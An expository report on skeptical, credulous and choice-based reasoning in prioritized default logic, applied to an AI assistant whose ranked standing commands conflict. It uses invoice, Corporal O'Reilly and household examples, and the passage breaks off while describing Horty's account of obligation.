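# Skeptical and credulous reasoning for AI systems whose ranked commands conflict

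## How can ranked commands leave several ways to comply?

Skeptical and credulous reasoning are two ways of drawing conclusions from rules that conflict. A skeptical reasoner accepts only what holds under every way of resolving the conflict, while a credulous reasoner accepts what holds under at least one. Logicians and computer scientists developed the distinction from the late 1970s onward, mostly for questions about what to believe, such as what to conclude about a person when two reliable generalisations conflict.

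The same choice arises for an AI system that works under instructions. The person instructing the system, called its principal, can give it standing commands, which apply whenever their condition holds until the principal withdraws them. Principals often rank their commands so that the lower-ranked one gives way in a conflict. If the ranking doesn't cover a conflict that comes up, the system has more than one coherent way to obey.

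Suppose the owner of a small firm gives an AI assistant three standing commands:

1. Pay a supplier's invoice on the day it arrives.
2. Pay nothing once the month's budget has run out.
3. File a copy of every invoice.

An invoice arrives late in the month, after the budget has run out. The assistant should clearly file a copy, but it is less clear whether it should pay.

### Default rules

The obvious way to write these commands in logic, as plain implications, can produce a contradiction. The commands become "if an invoice arrives, pay it" and "if the budget has run out, do not pay". When both conditions are true, they imply both "pay" and "do not pay". In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so the assistant could also prove that it should take unrelated actions, such as selling the office furniture.

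One could repair the first command by writing the exception into it, so that the system must pay if an invoice arrives and the budget has not run out. In *A tutorial on default reasoning*, Antoniou (1998) uses his own trip to work to explain why this kind of repair does not scale. He usually takes the bus, but not during a strike, when he is late, or when the streets are icy, and the list of exceptions has no natural end. Worse, an implication with all the exceptions written in gives no conclusion until he has established that none of them holds. He would spend the morning phoning news agencies to check, not reach work until the afternoon, and lose his job.

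What he needs is a rule that goes through unless something is known to stand against it. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default*, had already picked out the pattern: "In the absence of any information to the contrary, assume..." His default logic, which followed soon after, turns the pattern into a rule of inference. A default rule has the form

A : B / C

and reads: if A is known, and it is consistent to assume B, then conclude C. A is the prerequisite, B the justification and C the conclusion. In most ordinary rules the thing to assume and the thing to conclude are the same, which gives the form A : B / B. Logicians call such a rule normal.

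Let i stand for "an invoice has arrived", b for "the budget has run out", p for "pay the invoice" and f for "file a copy". The sign ¬ means "not". The owner's commands become

- command 1: i : p / p
- command 2: b : ¬p / ¬p
- command 3: i : f / f

A command counts as triggered when its prerequisite holds in the present situation. Here all three are triggered.

A default theory is a pair (W, D), where W is the set of facts the system knows for certain and D is a set of default rules. In the invoice case, W = {i, b} and D contains the three commands.

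W can also contain rules without exceptions, and these always defeat conflicting defaults. Antoniou gives an example from German law, where a foreigner who has committed a crime is usually expelled but a political refugee is not. He writes the first rule as a default and the second as a strict implication among the facts. If we add the fact that someone is a refugee, the default is blocked. Similarly, if the owner meant her second command as a hard limit, then "if b, then ¬p" belongs in W, command 1 gives way, and there is no puzzle left. The puzzle remains only if she would accept exceptions to either command, as people who write household rules for an assistant usually would. From here on, both commands are defaults.

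### Extensions, step by step

An extension is a coherent set of conclusions that results from applying as many default rules as consistency allows. Antoniou's procedure for finding one is easy to carry out by hand. We start with the facts and everything that follows from them. We then choose a rule whose prerequisite is in the set and whose justification does not contradict the set, add its conclusion, and repeat until no rule is left to apply. The result is an extension as long as no later conclusion has contradicted an assumption that an earlier rule relied on.

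Start with i and b and apply command 1. Its prerequisite i is in the set, and nothing in the set rules out paying, so p goes in. Now try command 2. Its prerequisite b is there, but its justification is ¬p, and the set already contains p, so the rule is blocked. Command 3 goes through and adds f. Nothing is left to apply. Writing Th(...) for a set of statements together with all their logical consequences, the first extension is

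E₁ = Th({i, b, p, f}).

Start again and apply command 2 first. Then ¬p goes in, command 1 is blocked, and command 3 still adds f:

E₂ = Th({i, b, ¬p, f}).

The filing command can come before or after the payment decision without affecting the outcome, so the four possible orders of application give only two results. In E₁ the assistant pays and files, and in E₂ it files but does not pay.

Reiter's definition of an extension rules out a third one in which the assistant files the copy and takes no view on payment. *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics* (Rintanen, 2011) states the definition as a guess followed by a check. One guesses a set E, then builds a new set in stages, starting from the facts. Each stage adds the conclusion of every rule whose prerequisite is already in the new set and whose justification E does not contradict. E is an extension exactly when the new set equals E.

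The guess E = Th({i, b, f}), which leaves payment undecided, fails. E is consistent with p and with ¬p, so command 1 adds p and command 2 adds ¬p. The resulting set is contradictory and therefore differs from E. Staying neutral on payment may still be sensible for the assistant, but that choice requires a policy in addition to the extensions.

Not every default theory has an extension. Antoniou's smallest example is a single rule that has no precondition and allows one to conclude ¬a on the assumption that a. Applying the rule contradicts the assumption it depends on, but not applying it leaves an applicable rule unused. A command of this kind would be "if nothing rules out sending the report, do not send it". Reiter proved that theories made up only of normal rules, which have the form A : B / B, always have at least one extension. A system whose commands all have this form therefore always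 has a coherent way to comply, and the only difficulty is that it may have several.

Rintanen observes that each conflict may double the number of extensions, so the total can grow exponentially with the size of the theory. The invoice case shows this, and also shows that the number depends on how a command is worded. Suppose three invoices arrive on the same day. If command 2 means "for each invoice, do not pay it", there are three separate conflicts and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 extensions, including one in which the assistant pays the first and third suppliers but not the second. If command 2 means "make no payments at all", a single payment defeats it and the other two payments then go through, so there are only two extensions, one in which the assistant pays all three invoices and one in which it pays none. The owner probably never thought about the difference between these two readings.

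### Commands and beliefs

Default logic began as a theory of what to believe. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, held that default inferences are best viewed as beliefs, which later observations may well modify or overturn. The standard example of a conflict, which Horty (2002) describes in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, is also about belief. Nixon was a Quaker, which is a good reason to think he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which is a good reason to think he was not. In Reiter's notation, the two rules are Qn : Pn / Pn and Rn : ¬Pn / ¬Pn. They produce two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not, as in the invoice case.

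The two cases have the same form, but p in the invoice case means that the invoice is to be paid, not that it is or will be paid. Nixon either was a pacifist or was not, so someone who picks the wrong extension ends up with a false belief that further evidence could correct. The assistant can't find out whether p is "correct" by checking the invoice, the bank account or the calendar. The owner can settle the matter with a ranking, a new command or an answer to a question.

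This reading has precedent. Horty notes a deontic interpretation of default logic, in which conclusions express what ought to be done, and says that it corresponds to a logic for normative reasoning that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen had proposed.

On the command reading, an extension mixes facts about the world (i and b) with things to do (p and f). It also contains every logical consequence of its members, so E₁ contains "pay the invoice or shred it" because it contains p. That sentence is merely uninformative as a belief, but it is alarming as an instruction because it seems to permit shredding. The assistant's tasks can instead be read off the conclusions of the rules it applied. For E₁, those rules are commands 1 and 3. Rintanen calls such rules the generating defaults, and they identify an extension uniquely.

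The other caution is that, whatever the assistant does, the conflict disappears from the formal record afterwards. If it pays, "the invoice is paid" becomes a fact and joins W, so Command 2 is blocked from the start and only E₁ survives. If it lets the day pass without paying, the opposite fact joins W and only E₂ survives. A record that shows no conflict is therefore no evidence that the assistant chose as the owner would have wished. A conflict between beliefs cannot be removed in this way, because becoming convinced that Nixon was a pacifist does not make him one.

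### Adding a priority

Suppose the owner now ranks the second command over the first, so the budget limit matters more than prompt payment. A priority is a ranking of rules that determines which one gives way in a conflict. Rintanen treats priorities as strict partial orders. In a strict order, two rules cannot each rank above the other. The order is also transitive, so if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z. Because the order is partial, some pairs of rules may have no ranking.

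Franz Baader and Bernhard Hollunder, whose method Rintanen describes, build the ranking into the stages of Reiter's construction. A rule is active if it could still be applied and would add something new. At each stage, a rule may contribute its conclusion only if no higher-ranked rule is active. In the invoice case, all three commands are active at the start, and command 1 has to wait because command 2 ranks above it. When we test E₂, commands 2 and 3 contribute ¬p and f. Command 1 is then permanently blocked, so the construction returns E₂ and E₂ passes the test.

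E₁ fails the same test. Command 2 cannot add ¬p, because E₁ contains p. But the construction does not contain p at any stage, so command 2 stays active, and command 1 cannot be applied while command 2 is active. The construction ends with i, b and f, without p. One extension remains, and the assistant should file the copy and leave the invoice unpaid.

Under this approach, priorities remove extensions and never add any. The several methods researchers have proposed for applying a ranking can disagree in harder cases, but they give the same answer on a conflict this simple.

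A ranking can also fail to order the commands that conflict. Suppose the owner had instead ranked both payment commands above filing. She would have ranked two of the three possible pairs, but both E₁ and E₂ would still pass the test, because only the payment commands conflict and she has not ranked them against each other. A conflict between triggered commands, neither of which ranks above the other, is called a tie.

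### Why rankings run out

The system might fill the gap itself by using general principles for ranking rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) covers the main ones. Under the specificity principle, the rule with the narrower condition takes precedence. Birds usually fly, but penguins, which are birds, usually do not, so one concludes that a given penguin does not fly. Lawyers also use *lex superior*, by which the higher-ranked rule prevails, and *lex posterior*, by which the later rule does.

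None of these helps the assistant much. Neither the arrival of an invoice nor the budget running out is a special case of the other, so neither command is more specific. Both commands come from the same person, so neither has higher authority. If the owner typed all three commands into one message, their order is poor evidence that she changed her mind between the first and the second.

The gap may also be more than an oversight. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), Horty treats default rules as a model of reasons for action and does not require every two rules to have a ranking. Some reasons may be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale on which one outweighs the other. Others are equal. His example of equality is a person who has carelessly promised each of two identical twins a private dinner on the same evening. The promises match in every respect that could matter, so there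 is no basis for ranking one above the other.

Commands can tie because they matter equally or because they are incommensurable, meaning that the principal has no settled way to compare them. A small advantage on one side should break only the first kind of tie. Suppose the supplier offers a one per cent discount for payment today. If prompt payment and the budget limit had mattered exactly equally to the owner, the discount should decide the matter in favour of paying today. If she hesitates just as much as before, the two were incommensurable for her. A system that treats every tie as exact equality will therefore treat trivial advantages as decisive when the principal would not.

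Horty's examples concern obligations that a person finds already in place, but the owner creates her own commands. She can stipulate that one outranks another whenever she likes, even if nothing in the commands themselves favours it. Horty's argument therefore gives no reason to think that a tie between commands must be permanent. But it does show that until she stipulates a ranking, there may be none for the system to discover.

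Owners also specify few priorities between commands. Twenty commands make 190 pairs, and transitivity settles only some of them. A single numbered list would settle them all, but it can't express every preference. For example, an owner may want the budget limit to prevail over an invoice for stationery but yield to one for electricity. She would have to foresee that conflict and write another command for it, and such conflicts are hard to foresee.

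Total rankings do have a computational advantage. Rintanen shows that for the method above, and for a related one by Gerhard Brewka, a total ranking makes reasoning with defaults easier by one level of the complexity hierarchy, and in many restricted cases makes it tractable. Partial rankings bring no similar advantage. A designer could therefore make reasoning easier by completing every ranking automatically, for instance by order of entry. But Brewka's method accepts an extension if some total ranking that respects the given priorities would generate it. In the invoice case, without a ranking of commands 1 and 2, some completions generate E₁ and the rest generate E₂. Completing the ranking arbitrarily therefore makes the choice of extension arbitrary too, and makes it one step earlier, where the owner is less likely to notice.

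The assistant has an unpaid invoice, an empty budget and two coherent ways to obey. It can limit itself to what the two extensions share, filing the copy and treating payment as undecided. It can pick one extension and carry out all of it. Or it can ask the owner which command should give way, which takes some of her attention and still leaves the invoice unpaid if she does not answer by the end of the day.

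## Why do methods for applying a ranking disagree?

All three options require the extensions to be worked out first. This was easy in the invoice case, where the usual methods agree, but they can disagree when carrying out one command triggers another. Two assistants using different methods can then start from the same commands, ranking and facts and each reach a single extension, but not the same one. With only one extension each, neither would detect a conflict or have to choose between skeptical and credulous reasoning.

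### Commands without conditions

The methods agree best on commands that apply whatever the circumstances. Gerhard Brewka's procedure for these, from 1989, works as follows:

1. List every total ranking that respects the priorities the principal has given.
2. For each total ranking, go through the commands from top to bottom.
3. Keep a command if its demand is consistent with the facts and with the demands already kept. Otherwise drop it for good.

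Each total ranking produces one set of kept commands, which Brewka called a preferred subtheory. Several rankings may produce the same set. *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives* (Hansen 2007) gives an example. Your mother asks you to buy cucumbers or spinach for dinner, your father wants no cucumbers, and your sister wants no spinach. Your sister ranks lowest, and neither parent outranks the other. There are two total rankings, one with each parent on top, and under both you keep your parents' requests and drop your sister's, so you buy spinach. The three requests conflict only when taken together, so a system that compares commands in pairs would miss the conflict.

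Hansen reports that, for unconditional commands, Brewka's procedure is provably equivalent to two others that researchers developed separately. It also gives the expected answer to an example in Ju and Liu's *Prioritized Imperatives and Normative Conflicts* (2011). A general orders a private to do A and B, a colonel forbids A and C, and a captain orders B and C. The private should do A and B but not C. Methods can still treat ties differently, though. If two speakers of equal or incomparable rank contradict each other, Brewka's procedure returns several sets, whereas Ju and Liu count the conflict as unresolvable because the private doesn't know what to do.

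Preferred subtheories use a less general kind of rule than Reiter's defaults, as Rintanen (1998) notes, and this matters when commands have conditions. Suppose you have two equally ranked commands: wear your boots if you go out, and don't wear them if you stay in. These commands never apply at the same time, and you are going out, so only the first applies. But Brewka's procedure, applied directly, compares only the demands "boots" and "no boots", which are inconsistent. One total ranking keeps the first command and the other keeps the second, so you can't conclude that you should wear your boots.

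The obvious fix is to consider only triggered commands. We then have to decide whether a command counts as triggered based on the current facts or on the facts after the system has carried out its other commands.

### Corporal O'Reilly's orders

Horty's standard test for this question is the order puzzle from *Defaults with priorities* (2007). Corporal O'Reilly takes orders from three officers, and a higher-ranking officer's orders have higher priority. Let w stand for "it is winter", h for "the heat is on" and o for "the window is open".

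- Colonel: whenever the heat is on, open the window. (h : o / o)
- Major: in winter, keep the window closed. (w : ¬o / ¬o)
- Captain: in winter, turn the heat on. (w : h / h)

Given that it is winter, Reiter's default logic gives two extensions if we ignore the ranking. Both contain h, because nothing opposes the Captain's order. One adds o and the other adds ¬o.

Hansen runs several methods on a puzzle of this form. The one he calls naive applies Brewka's procedure to the commands that the present facts trigger. Those facts don't yet include the heat being on, so only the Major's and the Captain's orders are triggered. The two orders are compatible, so under this method O'Reilly should turn on the heat and keep the window closed.

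The stepwise method goes down the ranking once and assumes, at each command, that O'Reilly has carried out the commands kept so far. The Colonel's order comes first, but we skip it because the heat isn't on. We then keep the Major's order and the Captain's. The heat is now on, but the method never returns to the Colonel's order.

Under the reconsidering method, we go back to the top of the ranking after every addition and add the highest-ranked command that is now triggered and can still be satisfied. We add the Major's order, then the Captain's. When we return to the Colonel's order, its condition holds, but the window is already closed. The result is again that the heat is on and the window is closed. The Baader–Hollunder construction, which settled the invoice case, gives the same answer for the same reason, since the Colonel's order is not yet active when the Major's is added.

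The fixpoint method, which Brewka and Thomas Eiter first proposed for default reasoning, starts with a guessed set of commands. We assume that O'Reilly satisfies all of them and collect every command that is then triggered. We accept the guess if Brewka's top-down procedure, applied to that collection, returns the same set. The guess "Major and Captain" fails because, with the heat on, all three orders are triggered, and the procedure keeps the Colonel's, drops the Major's and keeps the Captain's. The guess "Colonel and Captain" triggers the same three orders, and the procedure returns it unchanged. Under this method, O'Reilly should therefore turn on the heat and open the window.

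Hansen's own proposal, preferred maximally obeyable subsets, tests whether O'Reilly can avoid violating any of the kept commands, instead of whether their demands are consistent. A person can obey a conditional command without meeting its demand if the condition is false. If you tell Hansen to visit you if he goes to Luxembourg next month, he can stay at home all month without disobeying you. So we read each command as "either the condition is false or the demand is met" and go through them from highest rank to lowest. The Colonel's and the Major's orders pass together, since a closed window with the heat off violates neither. Adding the Captain's order would require the heat to be on and the window to be both open and closed, so we drop it. Of the two orders kept, only the Major's is triggered, so O'Reilly must keep the window closed and has no duty to turn on the heat.

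| Method | Heat | Window | Whose order O'Reilly disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, stepwise, reconsidering | on | closed | the Colonel's |
| Fixpoint | on | open | the Major's |
| Preferred maximally obeyable subsets | no duty to turn it on | closed | the Captain's, if he leaves the heat off |

Hansen's answer is not one of Reiter's two extensions, because it does not apply the Captain's order even though that order is triggered and unopposed, which Reiter's definition forbids. Hansen's method, unlike the Baader–Hollunder construction, can therefore return a result that is not a Reiter extension.

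It also has an odd result for the heating. On most definitions of "ought" that Hansen considers, O'Reilly has no duty to leave the heat off, because no officer asked for that. But Hansen tentatively suggests that an act is permitted only if it is compatible with obeying every command in some preferred set, and turning on the heat is not. So in practice O'Reilly should leave the heat off.

### How strong is a chain of commands?

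Three methods end with O'Reilly disobeying the most senior officer, which looks like the worst of the three outcomes. Varying the ranking helps show how they get there. Hansen does this with three commands: to go out, to wear a scarf if you go out, and not to wear a scarf. Each row of the table starts with the highest-ranked command.

| Ranking | Naive | Stepwise | Reconsidering | Fixpoint | Hansen |
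|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| go out; scarf if out; no scarf | out, no scarf | out, scarf | out, scarf | out, scarf | out, scarf |
| scarf if out; go out; no scarf | out, no scarf | out, no scarf | out, scarf | out, scarf | out, scarf |
| scarf if out; no scarf; go out | out, no scarf | out, no scarf | out, no scarf | out, scarf | no scarf, no duty to go out |

The bottom row is the order puzzle again. In the other two rows, the naive and stepwise methods violate a higher command to satisfy the lowest one. In the second row, the stepwise method violates the top command only because it considers that command before the command's condition holds.

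The reconsidering and fixpoint methods differ only in the bottom row, where each follows a recognisable principle. A ranking compares single commands, but the conflict is between one command ("no scarf") and a chain of two ("go out", and "scarf if out"). *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways of ranking the chain. Under the weakest-link principle, the chain takes the rank of its lowest-ranked command. "Go out" ranks below "no scarf" in the bottom row, so the chain loses there. Under the last-link principle, the chain takes the rank of its final command. "Scarf if out" outranks "no scarf" in every row, so the chain always wins.

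Liao and colleagues proved that, when the ranking is total, the reconsidering method (which they call Greedy) matches the weakest-link principle, and a version of the fixpoint method (Reduction) matches the last-link principle. They needed extra machinery to represent their version of Hansen's method (Optimization). This makes sense because Hansen's method gives up the step that started the chain, whereas the two link principles only determine which side of the conflict wins.

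In *Lexicographic priorities in default logic*, Rintanen compares whole extensions instead of ranking chains, much as a dictionary sorts words by the first letter on which they differ. In the order puzzle, the highest-ranked order on which Reiter's two extensions differ is the Colonel's. Only the extension with the window open satisfies it, so Rintanen's method selects that one.

### Horty's defence and Hansen's reply

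Horty argues that O'Reilly should turn on the heat and open the window. He says O'Reilly's job is to obey his orders exactly as the officers issued them, and that he faces a court-martial if he disobeys one without an acceptable excuse. The only acceptable excuse is that obeying the order would, in the situation, involve disobeying an officer of equal or higher rank. If O'Reilly turns on the heat and opens the window, he disobeys the Major, but the Colonel's order excuses him. If he turns on the heat and keeps the window closed, he disobeys the Colonel, and the Major's order doesn't excuse him because the Major ranks lower.

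Hansen finds the principle acceptable but disputes its application. At the start, he says, the heat is off, and O'Reilly can obey the Major without disobeying the Colonel. The two orders conflict only after he has followed the Captain's order, which ranks lowest and puts him in a position where he must violate a higher one. Hansen concludes that obeying the Captain "involves" disobeying a higher order, so the Captain's is the only order O'Reilly has an excuse to disobey.

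The disagreement depends on the word "involve". Turning on the heat contradicts neither of the higher orders alone, but it contradicts the two together, because once the heat is on, O'Reilly can't obey both. Horty judges O'Reilly's excuses after the heat is on, while Hansen asks whether he should have turned it on at all.

Hansen adds a case meant to show that the difference matters morally. You must fight a man if he attacks you, to defend yourself and your family. Your pacifist ideals, which rank lower, forbid you to fight him. A friend, whose request ranks lowest, asks you to provoke him, and you know that he would then attack. By Horty's reasoning, you may provoke him and then fight, since self-defence outranks your ideals. Hansen thinks you would rightly feel guilt, not just regret, for causing the situation that made you betray your ideals.

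Hansen also objects to how the fixpoint answer changes when commands are added or removed. If the Captain says nothing, O'Reilly must keep the window closed. Once the Captain, the most junior of the three, asks for heat, that duty disappears. Hansen finds it hard to explain why a lower-ranked command should cancel a duty that a higher-ranked command created. A defender of Horty could answer that the Captain's order only triggers the Colonel's order, which outranks the Major's and so cancels the duty.

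Neither argument carries over neatly to a single principal, because an assistant with one owner needs to know which outcome she would want, rather than have a separate excuse for each officer. Hansen also considers, and rejects, the idea that O'Reilly could reinterpret the orders so that they fit together, for example by taking the Major to have meant "keep the window closed unless the heat is on". He notes that judges do reinterpret laws this way, but he is concerned with commands that may come from different people and openly contradict each other. One owner presumably did mean her commands to fit together, so the idea deserves more weight in her case.

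Two sets of household commands show how much depends on this. In both, the highest-ranked command comes first.

- If you send a parcel by courier, insure it. Buy no insurance this month. Send this month's parcels by courier.
- If you mow the lawn, open the shed and put the mower away. Keep the shed shut. Mow the lawn on Saturdays.

Both cases have the form of the order puzzle. With the parcels, the sensible choice is ordinary post, as Hansen's method implies. With the lawn, most people would mow, open the shed for a minute and shut it again, as Horty's answer implies. The difference is in what the owner meant, which neither the form of the commands nor their ranking shows. She probably wants "keep the shed shut" to allow for mowing, but she probably doesn't want the ban on insurance to allow for couriers.

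Hansen suggests a test that helps with the top command, which is to ask whether making its condition false would count as doing what the speaker wanted. If the owner would be satisfied with "no courier, so no insurance needed", she meant "never send a parcel by courier uninsured". When the command is written that way, as an unconditional one, all the methods agree that the assistant should not use the courier. Rewriting the mowing command in the same way would make them all agree on not mowing, but in that example the command that needs rewording is the one about keeping the shed shut.

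### What Hansen's answer costs

Optimization, which gives up the lowest-ranked command to protect the higher ones, can give up too much. Liao and colleagues present an example, stated only in letters, in which a low-ranked command triggers two higher ones that contradict each other. Suppose an owner gives an assistant three commands, ranked from highest to lowest: "if you email the client, copy in nobody", "if you email the client, copy in the lawyer" and "email the client". The weakest-link and last-link principles both tell the assistant to email the client and copy in nobody. Optimization gives it no duty, because sending the email would force it to violate one of the two higher commands. If the owner had forgotten one of her copying rules, a routine email would never go out.

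Parent's *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic* (2011) gives another example. You ought to go to a birthday party, and if you go, you ought to tell the organisers that you are coming. The duty to tell them ranks higher, since they need to know the numbers. It is now settled that you will not tell them. If we keep the highest-ranked commands that can still be obeyed together, we keep "if you go, tell them" and drop "go", so you no longer have a duty to attend. Parent notes that this might seem counter-intuitive. Whether it is depends on why you ought to tell them. If telling the organisers was a courtesy, you should still go, but if the caterer has one plate per confirmed guest, staying at home is reasonable.

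Parent's remedy discards any set of commands whose total demands are strictly contained in those of another set, and only then consults the ranking. On the order puzzle, this again gives the open window. The Colonel's and Major's orders together demand only a closed window, while the Major's and Captain's demand a closed window and heat, so the procedure discards the first pair, which is Hansen's answer. Of the two remaining pairs, Colonel with Captain and Major with Captain, the ranking favours the one with the Colonel.

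Hansen discusses a similar case without a ranking. A professor tells a student to bring written work the next time they meet, and the student's mother wants him to see the professor. He has nothing written. Hansen thinks the student may choose whom to obey, and he doesn't consider it a defect that his method doesn't require the student to go to the meeting.

### Two extensions, or none

Liao and colleagues prove that a total ranking leaves exactly one extension under the reconsidering method and Optimization, as people naturally expect. A total ranking may leave more than one extension, or none, under the fixpoint method.

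One of their examples has the structure of these four commands, ranked from highest to lowest: (1) if the newsletter is on the website, email it to subscribers; (2) if you email it to them, put it on the website; (3) don't email it on public holidays; (4) email it on the first of the month. Today is the first of the month and a public holiday. If we guess that the assistant emails the newsletter and posts it, the top command supports emailing and outranks the holiday rule, so the guess stands. If we guess that it does neither, the two website commands are not triggered and the holiday rule outranks the monthly one, so this guess also stands. In the first extension, the website copy justifies the email, but the copy is there only because the assistant sent the email.

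Hansen gives a case in which Brewka's procedure has no extension. Your doctor says to wear a scarf if you go out, your friends ask you, in a single request, to go out without a scarf, and your aunt would like a letter. The commands rank in that order. Suppose a fixpoint contains the doctor's command. It must then also contain a command that has you go out, and only your friends' request does. But the procedure cannot keep both, because one demands a scarf and the other forbids it. Now suppose the fixpoint leaves out the doctor's command. Then nothing excludes your friends' request, so you go out. That triggers the doctor's command, which the procedure has to keep because it ranks highest. Both suppositions fail, so there is no fixpoint.

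All three commands are normal defaults, so without the ranking they must have an extension. They have exactly one, in which you go out without a scarf and write the letter. The fixpoint test removes that extension, which leaves none.

Hansen first says that in this case you do not even have to write to your aunt, but he later says that the approach makes everything obligatory. His definition supports the second description. It makes an act obligatory if the act follows from every preferred set of commands. When there are no preferred sets, there can be no counterexample, so every act is obligatory, including writing to your aunt, not writing to her, and selling your house.

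The same thing happens to skeptical reasoning in general. With no extensions, every sentence is a skeptical consequence and none is a credulous one. Skeptical reasoning is normally the more cautious kind, but here it authorises everything. Programmers can run into this without noticing. In Python, for instance, a check on whether every item in a list has some property returns true when the list is empty. An assistant that used such a check to see whether all its extensions included a payment would therefore pay when it had no extensions.

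Hansen's case relies on a request with two parts, but the same problem can arise without one. Liao and colleagues construct six commands with single demands, no two of equal rank, for which the fixpoint method also yields no result. Hansen's own method resolves the scarf case by dropping your friends' request, which asks you to violate a higher command. This leaves you obliged to write the letter.

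Even the correspondence between Greedy and the weakest-link principle no longer holds if the ranking has ties. Suppose an assistant has two tied commands, to invite the auditor and to invite the consultant. Two higher commands, also tied with each other, say not to invite the consultant if the auditor is coming, and not to invite the auditor if the consultant is coming. In an example of this form, Liao and colleagues find two extensions under Greedy, each with one guest. The weakest-link principle adds a third, in which the assistant invites both. A skeptical assistant can therefore conclude that it should not invite both if it uses Greedy, but not if it uses the weakest-link principle. *Prioritised Default Logic as Argumentation with Partial Order Default Priorities* (2016) handles partial rankings by completing them into total ones, as Brewka did.

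### Later verdicts on the puzzle

Researchers have not agreed on which method is right. Liao and colleagues decline to call any of their three procedures the right logic and treat the choice as depending on the application. Greedy is efficient, but Reduction and Optimization need a lot of computation for large sets of commands, at least in the paper's argument-based versions. A builder who chooses by speed will therefore choose Greedy, whose answer disobeys the Colonel.

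Work aimed at law tends to favour opening the window. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) says that the last-link principle is usually considered more reasonable for reasoning about norms, and adopts it, though users can switch to the weakest-link principle by changing one definition. In machine learning, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses Horty's logic to derive the moral obligations of an agent, trained by reward, from a ranking of reasons. If one such obligation can trigger another, a designer who adopts Horty's logic also adopts his answer to the puzzle.

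Examples are unlikely to settle the disagreement. Horty tested his method by comparing its results on examples with those of rival accounts, and Hansen did the same and reached the opposite conclusion. Both relied on their sense of what O'Reilly should do, which was the point in dispute.

### Before trusting a single extension

A system builder should first check whether carrying out one command can trigger another. If the facts settle whether each command's condition holds, and carrying out the commands can't change that, all five methods reduce to Brewka's procedure applied to the triggered commands, so the choice among them doesn't matter. But ordinary commands often do affect whether another command's condition holds. For example, the owner's rule to pay nothing once the budget has run out depends on payments that the assistant itself makes.

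If commands can trigger one another, the builder needs to know which method the software uses, and this may not be documented. The builder can test it quickly by giving the software O'Reilly's three orders. Heat on with the window closed suggests the reconsidering method or a cruder variant of it. Heat on with the window open suggests a fixpoint or last-link method, and a closed window with no duty to heat suggests a method like Hansen's.

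The system should also check how many extensions there are, because some methods may not produce exactly one even from a total ranking. If there are none, it should stop before computing what all extensions have in common.

Settings other than the ranking can also act as priorities. The 2025 reinforcement-learning design considers an agent that only has to satisfy each obligation to a sufficient degree, as measured by a threshold. The threshold and the ranking of reasons then together determine which obligation comes first, so a builder who inspects only the owner's ranking would miss the threshold's effect.

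When the stakes justify the computing time, the builder can run two methods based on different principles, such as reconsidering and Hansen's method, on the same commands. If each returns a single extension but the two extensions differ, the owner's ranking has not settled the case, even though either result alone would suggest that it had.

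## What follows from several extensions?

Suppose the software applies the ranking by one fixed method and still returns more than one extension, as it does for the invoice. In E₁ the assistant pays and files a copy, and in E₂ it files a copy without paying. To say what the owner's commands require, we need a rule that takes us from the extensions to one set of conclusions. Horty considers three:

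- Skeptical: accept a statement if it belongs to every extension. The accepted statements are the intersection of the extensions.
- Credulous: accept a statement if it belongs to at least one extension. The accepted statements are the union of the extensions.
- Choice: select one extension and accept everything in it.

In the invoice case, p means "pay the invoice" and f means "file a copy". If the choice policy happens to select E₁, the rules give these answers:

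| Statement | Skeptical | Credulous | Choice (E₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | yes | yes | yes |
| p | no | yes | yes |
| ¬p | no | yes | no |
| p and f | no | yes | yes |
| p and ¬p, as one statement | no | no | no |
| p or ¬p | yes | yes | yes |

Whatever belongs to every extension belongs to the selected one, and whatever belongs to the selected one belongs to the union. The skeptical answer is therefore always the smallest and the credulous answer the largest. If there is only one extension, all three answers are the same, so a builder who tests a system only on commands that don't conflict can't tell which rule it uses.

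Drew McDermott called reasoning from the union of the extensions "brave" and reasoning from their intersection "cautious", and papers on computational complexity still use his terms. David Touretzky, Horty and Richmond Thomason introduced "credulous" and "skeptical" for the same rules. Some authors also call it credulous to pick a single extension, which David Makinson named the choice option. The difference matters for an assistant, because it can carry out everything in one extension but can't carry out everything in the union.

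### Properties of the three answers

The intersection of the extensions is consistent as long as the facts are, since it is contained in a consistent extension. It is also closed under logical consequence. If every extension contains A and "if A then B", then every extension also contains B, because each is closed.

For the invoice, the intersection is Th({i, b, f}), where i is the fact that an invoice has arrived and b is the fact that the budget has run out. This set failed Reiter's test for being an extension, so the skeptical answer describes what the ways of complying have in common and is not itself a way of complying. The answer also depends on the choice to intersect statements. Intersecting the supporting arguments instead gives a smaller set when different extensions reach the same conclusion by different arguments.

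The union contains both p and ¬p, but not "p and ¬p", because no single extension contains that conjunction. Anything that follows from one member of the union is also in the union, but something that follows only from two members together may not be. If one software component writes the union to a task list and another reasons about that list with ordinary logic, the second can derive anything, including instructions unrelated to the original commands.

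Horty describes a repair that puts an operator B in front of each member of the union, where B(A) means "there is good reason to believe A". The Nixon example then gives B(pacifist) and B(not pacifist), which don't contradict each other, so one can safely close the result under logic. He objects that this avoids the original question of whether to conclude that Nixon was a pacifist, since we learn only that there are good reasons on both sides.

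He limits the objection to beliefs, and it is much weaker for commands. If the operator means "the owner requires", the repaired union contains the statements that she requires payment and that she requires non-payment. Together they describe her instructions accurately, and the assistant would need to tell her both if it asked for help.

Horty thinks that picking one extension is a sensible policy, or at least a common one, since people often adopt one coherent view and disregard the others. His difficulty with it is that it doesn't define a consequence relation, because two reasoners, or the same reasoner on different days, can pick different extensions. So the commands and the facts together don't determine what an assistant following this policy does, and anyone who wants to predict or audit its behaviour also needs to know how it picks an extension.

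### Two accounts of obligation

In *Reasoning with Moral Conflicts* (2003), Horty develops versions of the union and the intersection for obligations. He starts from the commands and their ranking instead of from ready-made extensions. In this report's terms, the construction has three steps:

1. Take the triggered commands.
2. Discard each one that is defeated, which means that a higher-ranked triggered command demands something incompatible with it. The commands that remain are binding.
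3. Form the maximal consistent subsets of the binding commands. These are sets whose demands are compatible with each other and with the facts, and to which we can't add another binding command without losing that compatibility.

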